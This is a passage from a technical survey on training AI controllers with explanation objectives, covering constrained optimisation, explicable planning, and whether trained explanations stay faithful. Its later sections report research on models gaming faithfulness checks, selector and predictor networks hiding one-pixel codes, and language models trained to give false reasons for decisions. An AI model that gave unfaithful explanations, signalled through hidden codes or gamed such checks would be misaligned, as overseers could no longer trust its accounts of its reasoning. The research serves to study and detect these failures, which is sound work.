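Any weighted average of two policies' occupation measures is the occupation measure of some policy. So for any two policies, there is a third whose return and explanation score both lie the same fraction of the way between theirs. A single randomised policy can therefore achieve any mixture of the two, which closes the gap left by D's position.

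Scores computed from a network's gradients fail the first condition. A gradient-based saliency map scores input $i$ by $|\partial \pi(a \mid s)/\partial s_i|$, which measures how much the probability of action $a$ would change if input $i$ changed slightly. The state and action alone don't determine this score, because it also depends on the policy at nearby states. Gross and colleagues trained 82 taxi policies that behaved identically and had the same occupation measure but differed in their sensitivity to their inputs, so no fixed table of rewards for states and actions could reproduce those sensitivities.

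The proof fails here because averaging two policies does not always average their saliency scores. In a one-step example, let $x$ be the brightness of one pixel, between 0 and 1. One policy brakes with probability $x$ and another with probability $1-x$, so both have a sensitivity of 1 to that pixel. The policy halfway between them brakes with probability ½ at any brightness, so its sensitivity is 0. An engineer can restore the average by storing both networks and picking one at random for each episode, but this means deploying two controllers with different explanations. The multiplier procedure may still work well for a single network, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

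Written reasons are an easier case. If a robot's text counts as part of its action and a frozen judge scores each text together with the observation, the explanation score has the required form. It loses that form if the engineer retrains the judge as the policy changes.

Real controllers can't represent every policy. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can come within $\varepsilon$ of any policy in every state, the resulting gap is at most proportional to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. They concede that typical networks don't meet this condition, since many output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. In their test, an agent had to reach a goal across one of two bridges while avoiding the shorter, unsafe one with 99% probability, and it learned to take the longer route. When they made it treat large blocks of the map as single squares, the gap grew,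 and with the coarsest blocks the agent could not learn a successful policy.

The theorem shows that the two problems have the same best value, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address how to find a policy that achieves it. At the critical multiplier, B alone, C alone and the best mixture of the two all score the same, so an engineer who knows the right weight still doesn't know how to mix them.

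### Taking the floor from a second policy

So far the engineer has known that 90 is a sensible floor. On a new task nobody knows the best achievable return, and a guess may be too lenient or impossible to meet. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, dealt with this problem for a different kind of added reward, a curiosity bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. The bonus helped greatly in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare, but hurt in James Bond. Their method, EIPO, maximises the sum of task return $J$ and bonus $H$ under an *extrinsic-optimality constraint*, "extrinsic" being the field's word for task reward:

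$$\max_{\pi}\ J(\pi) + H(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi')$$

Since the right-hand side is unknown, EIPO trains a second policy on task reward alone and uses its return as an estimate. A multiplier $\alpha$ changes the first policy's objective to $(1+\alpha)J + H$. $\alpha$ rises when the first policy earns less task reward than the second, which makes the bonus count for less, and falls when it earns more. The two policies share the part of the network that processes images and learn from each other's experience, which limits the extra computation and data needed.

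Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games. Training with the bonus at one fixed weight beat task-only training with probability 0.49, about chance, while EIPO beat it with probability 0.65. A variant that only kept the two policies similar, without the constraint, did no better than an ordinary bonus, so the constraint seems to matter. The researchers also tried several weights on a selection of games, and none helped consistently. EIPO outperformed weights tuned to each game, which suggests the best weight changes during training. With another curiosity bonus, EIPO's gains were less consistent.

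*Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) introduces HEPO, a successor to EIPO with a different reference policy. The paper studies robots that learn from hand-written hints, such as a reward for moving a gripper closer to a cabinet door. Training on the task reward alone often fails on such tasks, so its return is too low to be a useful minimum. HEPO instead requires the policy to do at least as well at the task as one trained on the hints alone. Over 29 simulated tasks, HEPO beat hints-only training with probability 0.62, while EIPO and a fixed-weight sum did no better than hints-only training. Twelve graduate students also wrote hints for opening a cabinet, and two of them accidentally rewarded the robot for moving away from it. HEPO reached a higher return than hints-only training with 9 of the 12 sets. HEPO is not guaranteed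 to converge to the best policy, and Lee and colleagues expect that the memory needed for two policies may hinder its use with large language models.

Neither team tested an explanation objective, though Chen and colleagues suggest that their method may suit other added rewards. EIPO's floor seems better suited to explanations. People write hints to help a robot with its task, so a policy trained only on hints is usually competent. A policy trained only to score well on explanations might barely be able to drive, and its return would be a very low floor. Among the four policies, explanation training alone would produce C, whose return of 80 would set a floor that excludes none of them. EIPO's floor can instead be too high. If task-only training finds A, the engineer must keep A, whatever the quality of its explanations. If it finds only a policy with a return of 85, the constraint allows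 B or D.

### Staying close to a trained policy

An engineer can protect a good controller's performance by training a new controller to copy its actions. Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2022) did this in *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability* to obtain clear saliency maps quickly. Gradient maps are fast to compute but noisy. Perturbation maps are made by blurring one part of the image at a time and recording how much the action probabilities change, which is slow but gives much clearer results. In a driving simulator that supplied an image every 0.05 seconds, one perturbation map took 0.97 seconds and one gradient map took 0.002 seconds.

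Their method, DIGR, starts from a trained policy $\pi_t$ and computes its perturbation maps $M^t$ in advance. It then trains a new policy $\pi_\theta$, with gradient map $G^\theta$, to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,M^t_i \le 0.1} G^\theta_i\right] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_t(s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(s)\big)\Big]$$

where $N$ is the number of input features. The left-hand term penalises the new policy for being sensitive to features that hardly mattered to the old one. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from the old policy's, so here the weight $\alpha$ multiplies the term that protects performance. This weight still needed tuning. Xing and colleagues set it to 0.01 for a grid-world task and the Atari game Breakout, and to 1 for driving.

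On all three tasks, the new policy performed about as well as the old one. It also withstood deliberate disturbances of the image much better, and copying alone accounted for little of that gain. In the grid world, where a red agent must fetch a green object, total saliency fell from 278 to 0 on empty squares and rose from 56 to 73 on the agent and its target.

These totals measure plausibility more than faithfulness, because the researchers decided beforehand which squares should matter. The target maps also describe the old policy. The new one takes similar actions but, like the taxi policies, may use its inputs differently. However, DIGR's penalty acts on the network's real sensitivity to small changes, and the added robustness suggests that it changed the controller as well as its maps. It would take an intervention test on the new policy to show whether the maps also predict what happens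 when a whole vehicle disappears from the image.

Copying, like FIPE's fidelity penalty, also discourages the new policy from correcting the old one's mistakes. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) refines the idea for simpler, readable policies. It derives a bound on the difference in performance between an expert and its readable copy, with one term for how similar their actions are and another for how good the copy's actions are by the expert's standards.

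### Plans that need less explanation

A robot can also save explanations by doing what people expect. Researchers call such behaviour *explicable*. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, built this choice into a planner, a program that computes a sequence of actions from a model of the task instead of learning a policy. Their planner, MEGA, has two models, the robot's own and the one that a human observer has of the robot. An explanation $\mathcal{E}$ is a list of corrections to the observer's model. MEGA looks for a plan $\pi$ and an explanation that minimise

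$$|\mathcal{E}| + \alpha\,\big(C(\pi) - C^*\big)$$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of corrections, $C(\pi)$ is the plan's cost to the robot and $C^*$ is the cost of the robot's best plan. After the corrections, the plan must look optimal to the observer. With $\alpha = 0$, the robot follows whichever plan needs the least explanation, whatever it costs. With a large $\alpha$, it follows its own best plan and explains as much as necessary.

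In one example, a robot searches a damaged building while a commander outside looks at an old map. With a low $\alpha$, the robot clears rubble from a corridor and reports one correction, that another path is blocked. With a high $\alpha$, it goes through a gap where a wall has collapsed, a plan that has a lower cost but takes three corrections to explain. Chakraborti and colleagues also showed plans of this kind to 27 people. On average, the robot's best plans had a cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections, compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed 1, and fully explicable plans had a cost of 16 and needed none. With these averages, the formula would choose the explicable plan for $\alpha$ below about 0.13, the compromise up to 0.5, and the robot's best plan above that. Participants asked for explanations less often when the plan was explicable, but still asked about a third of the time.

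MEGA's corrections are all true, but they can mislead when $\alpha$ is low. The commander, told only about the blocked path, will conclude that clearing the rubble is the best option. The robot's map contains a better route, but the robot cleared the rubble partly because the better route would have taken longer to explain.

MEGA requires the observer's model, and its search is slow. One bartending problem took over 90 minutes when there were ten differences between the models. Later work kept the trade-off but changed the safeguards. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) has a chapter on balancing the two kinds of behaviour. *Explicable Policy Search* (Gong and Zhang) moved from planning to learned policies and maximised return plus a weighted explicability score. *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2023) added a safety bound, because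 what people expect of a robot may be unsafe. *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) replaced the weighted sum, which guarantees no particular level of task performance, with a minimum return. The agent maximises explicability subject to that minimum and to separate safety limits.

### What a floor leaves unprotected

Rare events have little effect on whether a policy meets a floor on expected return. Suppose that once in 1,000 deliveries a person steps out away from a crossing, and the robot always hits them. With a penalty of 100 per collision, this lowers the average return by 0.1, so a policy that would otherwise average 90.2 would still meet a floor of 90. Testing might also miss the problem, since 1,000 test deliveries have a 37% chance of including no such event. The engineer could set a separate limit on collisions, but would need many more trials to estimate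 the collision rate accurately.

Two recent methods replace the single average. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) keeps a robot's actions close to those of a human operator who sometimes takes over, and gives each state its own multiplier so that good agreement in other states can't offset a large deviation in one. However, the operator provides no data for states that only the learned policy visits. Andam and colleagues apply the floor to the *worst-case* return, the return when an adversary alters each observation within a small limit, because policies with a high ordinary return can fail badly then. This protects against sensor noise and tampering, but not against a street unlike any in training.

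The floor also protects only what the reward measures. If the reward leaves out hard braking and blocked wheelchair ramps, explanation training may increase both without lowering $J$. For example, if the judge prefers short reports about a single cause, a robot could earn better explanation scores by stopping abruptly in front of every obstacle instead of steering around several at once. If the robot could earn a reward of 100 and the floor is 90, such changes can lower the reward by up to 10 points, and training will lower it by the full 10 if that raises the explanation score.

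A floor on return also does not make explanations faithful. Suppose two versions of policy D both have a return of 90 and an explanation score of 0.70, but one brakes for people and the other brakes for painted stripes, like the robot described earlier. Both versions would get the same result under any weight and any floor on $J$ or $E$. An intervention test could tell them apart, and the engineer could add it as a constraint. But training would then optimise the policy for that test too, so the engineer would need a second test that is not used in training to learn whether the explanations had become more faithful.

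## Why a trained explanation can stop matching the decision

A judge that scores explanations receives a map or a sentence, and perhaps the accompanying action, but not the computation that produced them. Many computations can yield the same map and action, much as equally good policies can rely on different inputs (the Rashomon effect), and an explanation objective rewards them all equally. Training settles on whichever is easiest to reach or is penalized least by the rest of the objective, which may not be the computation the explanation describes.

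This is a case of *Goodhart's law*. As *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once officials used them for control. Marilyn Strathern later generalised this to any measure that becomes a target. A score for explanations is informative as long as high-scoring explanations tend to be faithful, but optimising the score can end that tendency.

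### A code in the highlights

One popular design seems immune to the problem. A *selector* network looks at the whole input and picks a few features to show, and a *predictor* network must decide from those features alone. The highlights are then everything the predictor saw. Designers usually train the two networks together to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(a \mid x_S) - \lambda\,|S|\big]$$

where $S$ is the set of features shown, $q(a \mid x_S)$ is the probability that the predictor gives to the right action $a$, and $\lambda$ is a charge for every feature shown, which keeps the explanation short.

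Suppose the delivery robot's camera has 10,000 pixels, the robot only has to choose between "brake" and "go", and $\lambda$ is 0.001. In the solution the designer hopes for, the selector shows 200 pixels, covering either the pedestrian or the empty path, and the predictor gives the right action a probability of 0.99. The objective is then $\log 0.99 - 0.2 \approx -0.21$. But the two networks can do better:

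1. The selector examines the whole image and detects a pedestrian.
2. It leaves the top-left pixel visible and blanks out the other 9,999.
3. The predictor has learned that a visible top-left pixel goes with braking, so it brakes.
4. When the path is clear, the selector shows the bottom-right pixel instead, and the predictor goes.

The actions are the same and the objective rises to about −0.011. The top-left pixel shows a bit of sky whose colour is irrelevant. Such a code can arise in training without anyone designing it. If the selector happens to show that pixel slightly more often in braking frames, the predictor does better by using the correlation, and the selector then does better by strengthening it.

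This explanation gets a perfect score on a sufficiency test of the predictor, because the predictor receives only the marked pixel. Editing the camera image does expose the code, since recolouring the marked pixel does not change the robot's decision, but erasing the unmarked pedestrian makes the robot go.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* argues that the whole design is misleading for this reason. Nothing in the design stops the selector from deciding first and then picking whatever will make the predictor agree. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) calls the problem leakage and distinguishes two forms. In *label leakage*, the choice of features encodes the answer, as in the robot's code. In *feature leakage*, it encodes the values of features that the explanation leaves out.

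### When leaking is the best solution

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that joint training favours leakage in two cases. In one, which is also the robot's case, the input fully determines the right answer. If there are also at least as many features as possible answers, the best joint solution never shows more than one feature. The proof counts the masks that the selector can use as signals. An image of a handwritten digit with 28 × 28 pixels allows 785 different masks that show at most one pixel, and the selector needs only ten, one for each digit. There are 307,721 masks that show at most two pixels, which leaves room to signal how uncertain the answer is too.

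The other case involves features that determine which rule applies. In Jethani and colleagues' example, a model predicts whether a patient with chest pain will die. Troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, may determine whether cardiac imaging or a chest X-ray is more informative. The selector can show the imaging when troponin is abnormal and the X-ray when it is normal. Which of the two is shown already identifies the rule to apply, so showing troponin as well would add the penalty $\lambda$ without improving the prediction. The explanation then omits troponin, even though it mattered for every patient. The proof assumes that each rule uses a different set of features.

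To detect leakage, Jethani and colleagues built EVAL-X, a separate evaluator that learns from images in which a coin flip decides whether to hide each pixel. These random masks carry no information about the digit, so the evaluator can learn only from the pixels' values. Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor in the same way and then trains the selector to satisfy it, so the two can't agree on a code. They compared it with two established joint methods, L2X and INVASE, on handwritten digits:

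| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same highlights |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X identified digits with 96.0% accuracy while showing a single pixel per image. Given the same pixel, EVAL-X did little better than guessing among the ten digits. On artificial data in which one feature selected the rule, REAL-X highlighted that feature every time, while the joint methods highlighted it in 24% to 62% of cases. Two radiologists ranked the highlights from four methods on 50 chest X-rays, and REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08. However, they judged whether the highlights were enough for a diagnosis, not whether they showed how the model decided.

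### Switch features

Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, extended the proof to what they call a *switch feature*, which matters only through the range its value falls in. Suppose the robot brakes for people within two metres by day and within five metres at night. Its light-sensor reading matters only as "day" or "night". The selector can show the reading by day and hide it at night, and the predictor can treat a blank as "night". This loses no accuracy and saves $\lambda$ on every night-time decision, so it beats the solution that always shows the reading. If 60% of deliveries are made in the dark, the explanation omits the light level in those cases, although the light level is always relevant.

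In general, the networks can leave a switch feature out of the explanation at least as often as its most common range occurs. The result holds for any number of possible answers, including continuous ones, and doesn't require each rule to use different features. It shows that a better-scoring leaky solution exists, but not that training will find it. In the experiments, training often did. Ellinson and colleagues used three artificial tasks whose switch feature fell into each of its two ranges half the time, so a leaky solution could leave it out in 50% of cases. INVASE marked the feature as important in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%. REAL-X and the new method, Hide&Seek, marked it in a median of 100% of cases.

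To achieve this, REAL-X's predictor must handle any random subset of features, which is hard because the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of features. Hide&Seek keeps the joint training but replaces each hidden feature with a value drawn at random from that feature's normal range of values. A hidden light reading then looks like a real one, but at night it would wrongly indicate daylight 40% of the time, so hiding it reduces accuracy. The method actually replaces only a proportion of each feature, which makes training easier. A Hide&Seek run took 5 seconds, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and well over an hour for INVASE.

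The guarantee against leakage holds only for an idealised version, in which the selector shows or hides each feature completely and the replacements fit the visible features. The working version draws each replacement independently, so a daylight reading beside a black camera image could still reveal that the image is a replacement. This seems to matter little in practice, since Hide&Seek still marked the switch feature in over 99.4% of cases with correlations of up to 0.9 between features. But stopping leakage doesn't guarantee accurate highlights. With real credit-card records as inputs, 28% to 39% of the features Hide&Seek selected in the switch tasks were irrelevant.

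### Gaming the checks

A designer might respond by adding a faithfulness measure to the objective. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that a high score on such a measure can mean little. Their model classified film reviews as positive or negative and highlighted the words that mattered. Two faithfulness measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, require running the model on reviews with words missing, which are easy to recognise. The researchers therefore wrapped the model in a program that passed intact reviews through unchanged, reported full confidence when it detected only highlighted words, and reported no confidence when it detected only the remaining words.

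With the wrapper, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention-based highlights, although the predictions and highlights for real reviews stayed the same. Even random highlights had a higher combined score with the wrapper than any ordinary method had without it. A controller could in principle learn to raise its scores in the same way, because deletion tests give it images unlike any real street.

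Hsia and colleagues also defeated EVAL-X by taking the model's answer first and then highlighting the words in the review most typical of that answer. With ten words, EVAL-X was right 83.7% of the time and the model itself 92.5%. That gap was too small to count as leakage by the researchers' threshold. The method worked because EVAL-X, used this way, checks whether the highlighted words predict the correct answer, and words can do that without having influenced the model. Similarly, a robot that brakes for painted stripes could pass the check by highlighting the pedestrian whenever it brakes.

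Hsia and colleagues built these tricks by hand, so their work doesn't show that ordinary training would discover them. There is evidence that optimising a faithfulness measure can be harmless. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes a search for the highlights with the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Those highlights remained competitive on three of four other measures, although random highlights did best on the fourth. The search changes only the highlights, while training on an explanation objective also changes the model and so has more ways to raise the score.

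### Maps that change more than the model

Leakage requires a selector. A loss on attribution maps can fail without one, as Dembinsky and colleagues found with their clothing classifiers. They pasted each garment onto a photograph and added one of three shortcuts that tended to match the label: a coloured square, a particular kind of background, or a tint over the whole picture. They then compared four objectives, each of which used a mask of the garment:

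- *Sufficiency* trains the classifier on pictures that show only the garment.
- *Uncertainty* trains it to give every class the same probability when the garment is covered.
- *Invariance* penalises any part of the attribution map that lies outside the garment.
- *Alignment* rewards similarity between the map and the mask.

The Invariance and Alignment objectives act on the map, and they raised plausibility far more than accuracy. Even their small gains in accuracy may be overstated, because the researchers reported results for the trade-off weight that did best on the pictures with scrambled shortcuts.

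Sufficiency acts on the training pictures instead, and it raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. It also changed which evidence the classifiers used, which Dembinsky and colleagues tested by showing them only the garment or only the shortcut. After training with Sufficiency, accuracy shifted towards the garment most reliably for coloured squares and for backgrounds that usually matched the label. The effect was weaker for tints, since cutting out the background leaves the tint on the garment. Uncertainty rarely helped and often made the classifiers worse at recognising the garment too. Combining all four objectives produced large shifts in some settings but didn't reliably preserve the gains from Sufficiency.

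The map can change much more than the classifier because the training used gradient maps, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. Suppose a classifier's confidence that it sees a coat is 0.9 whenever the coloured square's brightness is above 0.5, and 0.1 otherwise. At a brightness of 0.8, a tiny change has no effect on the confidence, so the map leaves the square blank. Yet blacking out the square would cut the confidence to 0.1. Training can therefore satisfy a loss on the map by flattening the response around the training pictures, while the classifier still depends on the square.

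The results for other kinds of map fit this account. Maps from other gradient-based methods also improved, but the improvements were weaker and less consistent for perturbation maps, which depend on larger changes to the picture. If the classifier had fully switched to using the garment, one would expect those maps to improve as well.

Training may also shift both the classifier and the map, but by different amounts. For example, the square might account for 90% of a classifier's decision and 85% of its map before training, and 60% of the decision and 10% of the map afterward. The classifier is better and its map looks far more sensible, but the map now understates the square's influence by 50 percentage points instead of 5.

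Dembinsky and colleagues interpret the fall in faithfulness after training with all four objectives combined this way. They measured faithfulness by altering pixels in the map's order of importance, once from the most important and once from the least, and recording when the classifier changed its answer. Invariance and Alignment sometimes raised the score, mainly for gradient maps. Sufficiency often lowered it, even though it doesn't act on the map, so a fall in faithfulness doesn't prove that optimising the map caused it. A classifier that depends on one small square may be easier to map than one that recognises garments.

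The researchers describe agreement with human masks as a proxy subject to Goodhart's law, but they don't reject training for it altogether. They think it can work when the target reflects real causes, and cite a model for finding cracks in metal that learned from the physical stress around the crack's tip.

### The same kind of rule with true and false reasons

Written reasons are even less tied to the decision than maps, which are computed from the network. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no by a hidden rule. Each question was whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violated a policy. Each case had ten fields, such as price and colour, and the rule was a decision tree that used one to four of them.

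A third of the models learned only the answers, a third learned to add the true reason after each answer, and a third learned to add a false reason taken from a second tree that used entirely different fields. For example, a model that flagged requests because logging was off might cite the user's access to tools. Zhong and colleagues kept only models with over 95% accuracy on new cases and retrained the rest, so models that gave false reasons could still follow their real rule that accurately. Because of this filter, the experiment can't show whether learning false reasons makes the task harder.

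The researchers then measured how well the reasons helped an outsider predict the models' behaviour. A stronger language model received ten of a model's decisions and inferred a rule, which another language model applied to 90 further cases. The table gives the share of correct predictions, with and without extra information:

| Reasons learned in training | Ten decisions only | With the written reasons | With gradient-based attribution |
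|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| True | 73.0% | 81.8% | 79.4% |
| False | 75.0% | 73.1% | 78.7% |

True reasons helped more than any tool that examined the models' internals. False reasons were slightly worse than no reasons, though the drop of 1.9 points is within the margin of error. False reasons hurt the inferred rules more, lowering a score for naming the right fields from 64 to 56. Gradient-based attribution, which measures how strongly each field affects the answer, helped whether the reasons were true, false or absent. Other ways of reading the models' internals did not reliably help.

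Zhong and colleagues planted the false reasons deliberately. Their experiment shows that a model can perform well while giving false reasons, but not that an explanation objective would produce them unprompted. A judge who rewarded clear, specific reasons without knowing the rule would have no basis for preferring the true ones in any single case. Over many cases, the judge might notice that the reasons were inconsistent, and faithful explanations must be consistent. Because the answer came from one tree and the reason from another, the same reason could accompany "yes" in one case and "no" in the next.

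### From classifiers to controllers

All these experiments involved single decisions on fixed data. A controller's decisions affect what it encounters next, so applying the findings to controllers takes some inference.

Return depends on the actions, not on how the networks communicate them. With a one-pixel code, the selector can work out the action a good policy would take and signal it by highlighting one pixel. The network that reads the pixel then takes that action, so the two networks collect the same return as that policy. If the designer trains on return minus a penalty per highlighted pixel, showing more pixels only lowers the total. Steering angles need more signals than "brake" and "go", but choosing two pixels out of 10,000 already allows about 50 million. The proofs don't show whether trial-and-error training would find such a code, which is an empirical question.

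The remedies may transfer less well. EVAL-X and REAL-X learn from a fixed set of inputs, and Hide&Seek draws its replacements from one, so designers would probably have to keep updating all three as the policy reaches new states, as with the judge in the feedback loop described earlier. The finding that a map can change more than the model should apply to any policy that computes its actions from images with a similar network, but this too is inferred from results on classifiers.

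Explanations based on the attribution maps of already trained game-playing agents often fail when researchers test them directly. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) describes work from 2020 by Atrey, Clary and Jensen, who intervened in Atari games to check claims that people had based on such maps. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, they mirrored the wall. They found that explanations based on the maps were frequently unfalsifiable and did not hold up, and recommended using the maps to explore ideas about an agent rather than to explain it. These agents had not been trained to improve their maps, so an explanation objective could not have caused the failures. Another team had built the map into the agent but validated it against human eye movements, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. Interventions like those in the 2020 study remain uncommon.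 According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers typically produce maps for a single agent in a few situations and interpret them by eye.

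## Experiments on simulated agents and network controllers

Most experiments on explanation objectives for controllers use small neural networks in games, simulated robots and simulated mobile networks, where it is practical to train the same controller with and without the objective. Nearly all of these studies report how the objective affected the return, but many don't test whether it made the explanations more faithful.

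### Predicting explanations as a side task

Some of the largest performance gains come from the odd-one-out rooms of Lampinen and colleagues. Each room has four objects, one of which is unique in one respect, such as colour. In every other respect the objects come in pairs, so an agent that looks at only three of them can't tell which is the odd one. In the three-dimensional version, the agent sees only part of the room at a time and often has to compare objects from memory. The environment produced sentences explaining each choice and sentences naming the relevant properties of each object the agent faced.

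Agents that learned to predict these sentences solved the task more than 90% of the time in both the 2D and 3D versions. Agents without explanations stayed near chance in 3D. In 2D, they learned to solve the task only when position or colour was the relevant feature, and they generally did not learn to use shape or texture.

A harder task required agents to experiment. Each episode had four trials, and a single feature determined the reward in all four. This feature varied between episodes. In the first three trials, the agent had a magic wand that could change one object's colour, shape or texture. It could use the wand to make an object unique, then pick that object up and see whether this earned a reward. The fourth trial had no wand, and its reward was ten times as large. Agents without explanations did not learn this task, but agents with explanations succeeded at a high rate, even when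 they had to change one object and then pick up a different one that the change had made unique.

Any side task gives a network more to learn from, so Lampinen and colleagues ran several controls:

- Reconstructing the whole camera image provides far more information than a sentence does. In 2D, agents that did this without explanations performed poorly, and agents that had explanations without reconstruction performed well.
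- Sentences about objects in the room that ignored the agent's behaviour helped much less than sentences that responded to it. Sentences drawn at random from any room did not help at all.
- Giving the agent the explanations as input, instead of training it to predict them, did not help and could even interfere with the benefit of predicting them.

These controls are strong evidence that the content of the explanations caused the gains. The researchers trained only two to five agents per condition, but the differences were very large.

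Lampinen and colleagues did not test faithfulness. The nearest evidence is the experiment described earlier, in which agents usually chose by the feature their explanations mentioned. Explanations and behaviour therefore tended to agree across episodes, but the researchers did not compare the agent's predicted sentence with its choice in each episode. They could, for example, have recoloured an object and checked whether the sentence and the choice changed together.

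Later work supports the gain in performance and helps to explain when it occurs. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) found again that agents learned odd-one-out tasks much more effectively with explanations. *State2Explanation* (2023) matches descriptions of game-relevant concepts to the states they describe, uses the match to give the agent extra reward during training, and shows the same descriptions to users afterwards as explanations. It aims to make agents learn faster and users better informed, but neither result would show that the explanations are faithful.

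*State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that side tasks help most when the agent must predict something that matters for the task but isn't in its current observation, because it then has to remember the past or infer what is hidden. This fits the results from the 3D rooms, where sentences about each object's properties helped more than sentences about the reward. It also fits a null result that Lampinen and colleagues mention from earlier work on a simple symbolic task.

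### Training an agent on its own attribution map

The saliency-guided Q-networks of Bertoin and colleagues add two losses to ordinary training. The consistency loss is the masking penalty described earlier. The self-learning loss is

$$L_{SL} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Big[\mathrm{BCE}\big(M_\theta(f_\theta(\tau(s)), a),\; M_\rho(Q_\theta, s, a)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\tau$ blends the camera image $s$ with a random photograph, and the encoder $f_\theta$ compresses the result into the features that the agent uses to act. The decoder $M_\theta$ must use these features to predict $M_\rho$, a map of which pixels mattered in the original image. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) measures the prediction error. To keep this error low, the encoder has to preserve information about the important pixels despite the distracting photograph.

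Bertoin and colleagues trained agents on five simulated tasks, such as walking and catching a ball in a cup, always with the same background. For the "easy" test, they then replaced the background with videos, and for the "hard" test they also replaced the ground and shadows. The table gives the average return over the five tasks.

| Training | Original scene | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
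| Ordinary | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| With consistency loss | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| With self-learning loss | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| With both losses | 938 | 906 | 747 |

Adding the consistency loss to the self-learning loss made no difference to the return in the original scene but doubled it in the hard test. Return in the training conditions therefore did not show which agent would perform better in other conditions. The same was true of the taxi policies, which behaved identically until the task became longer.

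The comparison with ordinary training is somewhat unfair, because the ordinary agents were never trained on blended photographs. Two rival methods that were, SODA and SVEA, averaged 430 and 468 in the hard test, so exposure to altered images explains part of the gain but probably not most of the remaining gap to 747.

Bertoin and colleagues judged the maps by eye. After training with both losses, the maps highlighted the simulated body and little of the background. The consistency loss is a kind of sufficiency test, but the agent was trained on it, so a good score would not be independent evidence. The altered scenes are better evidence because they change pixels that the maps mark as unimportant. The agents kept most of their return in those scenes, which suggests that they relied less on the background. However, this doesn't test whether the map for a particular frame ranks the pixels correctly.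 The agent's decoder also supplies the map at run time, so users see a prediction of the attribution map, which could have its own errors.

*Learning to Explain* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) used human labels instead of the agent's own maps. People marked which parts of some game screens belonged to which concept, such as the player's character, and a separate network learned to label further screens. The agent then trained on its usual loss plus a weighted penalty for attention that differed from those labels. After five million steps, it outscored an ordinary agent in five of six Atari games, by 18% (Space Invaders) to 76% (Seaquest), and roughly tied in Pong. Its architecture also differed from the ordinary agent's, so the labels may not have caused the gains.

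Ji and colleagues defend the faithfulness of the explanations with a proof. In their design, each concept has a fixed vote for certain actions, and the agent adds up the votes, weighted by its average attention to each concept. They prove that lowering a concept's weight never moves the agent's choice closer to that concept's vote. The proof covers only the last step of the computation. Under the same equations, the agent's choice depends on the screen only through those averages, and an average over the screen doesn't by itself record where anything is. An agent that plays Pong well must respond to the ball's position, so its attention weights presumably encode that position in a way that the labels "ball" and "paddle" do not reveal. This would be a form of the leakage described earlier. An intervention test could check for it, for example by moving the ball and recording how the averages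 change.

### Narrowing attention in teams

When several robots work together, an explanation of one robot's action can name the teammates whose messages influenced it. Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, tried to make such explanations easier to find. Their policies are graph attention networks, in which each agent combines messages from the whole team, itself included, using weights that sum to 1. They added the entropy of these weights to the loss:

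$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathcal{L}^{PPO}_t(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{H}(\alpha_t(\theta))\big], \qquad \mathcal{H}(\alpha) = -\sum_i \alpha_i \log \alpha_i$$

$\mathcal{L}^{PPO}$ is the ordinary loss of a common reinforcement learning algorithm, $\alpha$ contains the attention weights, and $\lambda$ is the trade-off weight. Entropy is highest when an agent attends equally to all agents and zero when it attends to a single agent, so minimising it makes attention more selective.

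Kailas and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. They measure how different an explanation is from its complement, in which every attention weight $\alpha$ is replaced by $1-\alpha$, by summing $|2\alpha - 1|$ over all pairs of agents. This distance is smallest when attention is uniform and largest when each agent attends to only one. But it can stay the same when entropy changes, because it starts to grow only when one weight exceeds ½. With five agents, uniform weights of 0.2 give each agent a distance of 3. Splitting attention equally between two agents cuts the entropy from 1.61 to 0.69 but leaves the distance at 3. The distance also depends only on the attention weights, so the argument can't show whether the weights account for the agents' actions.

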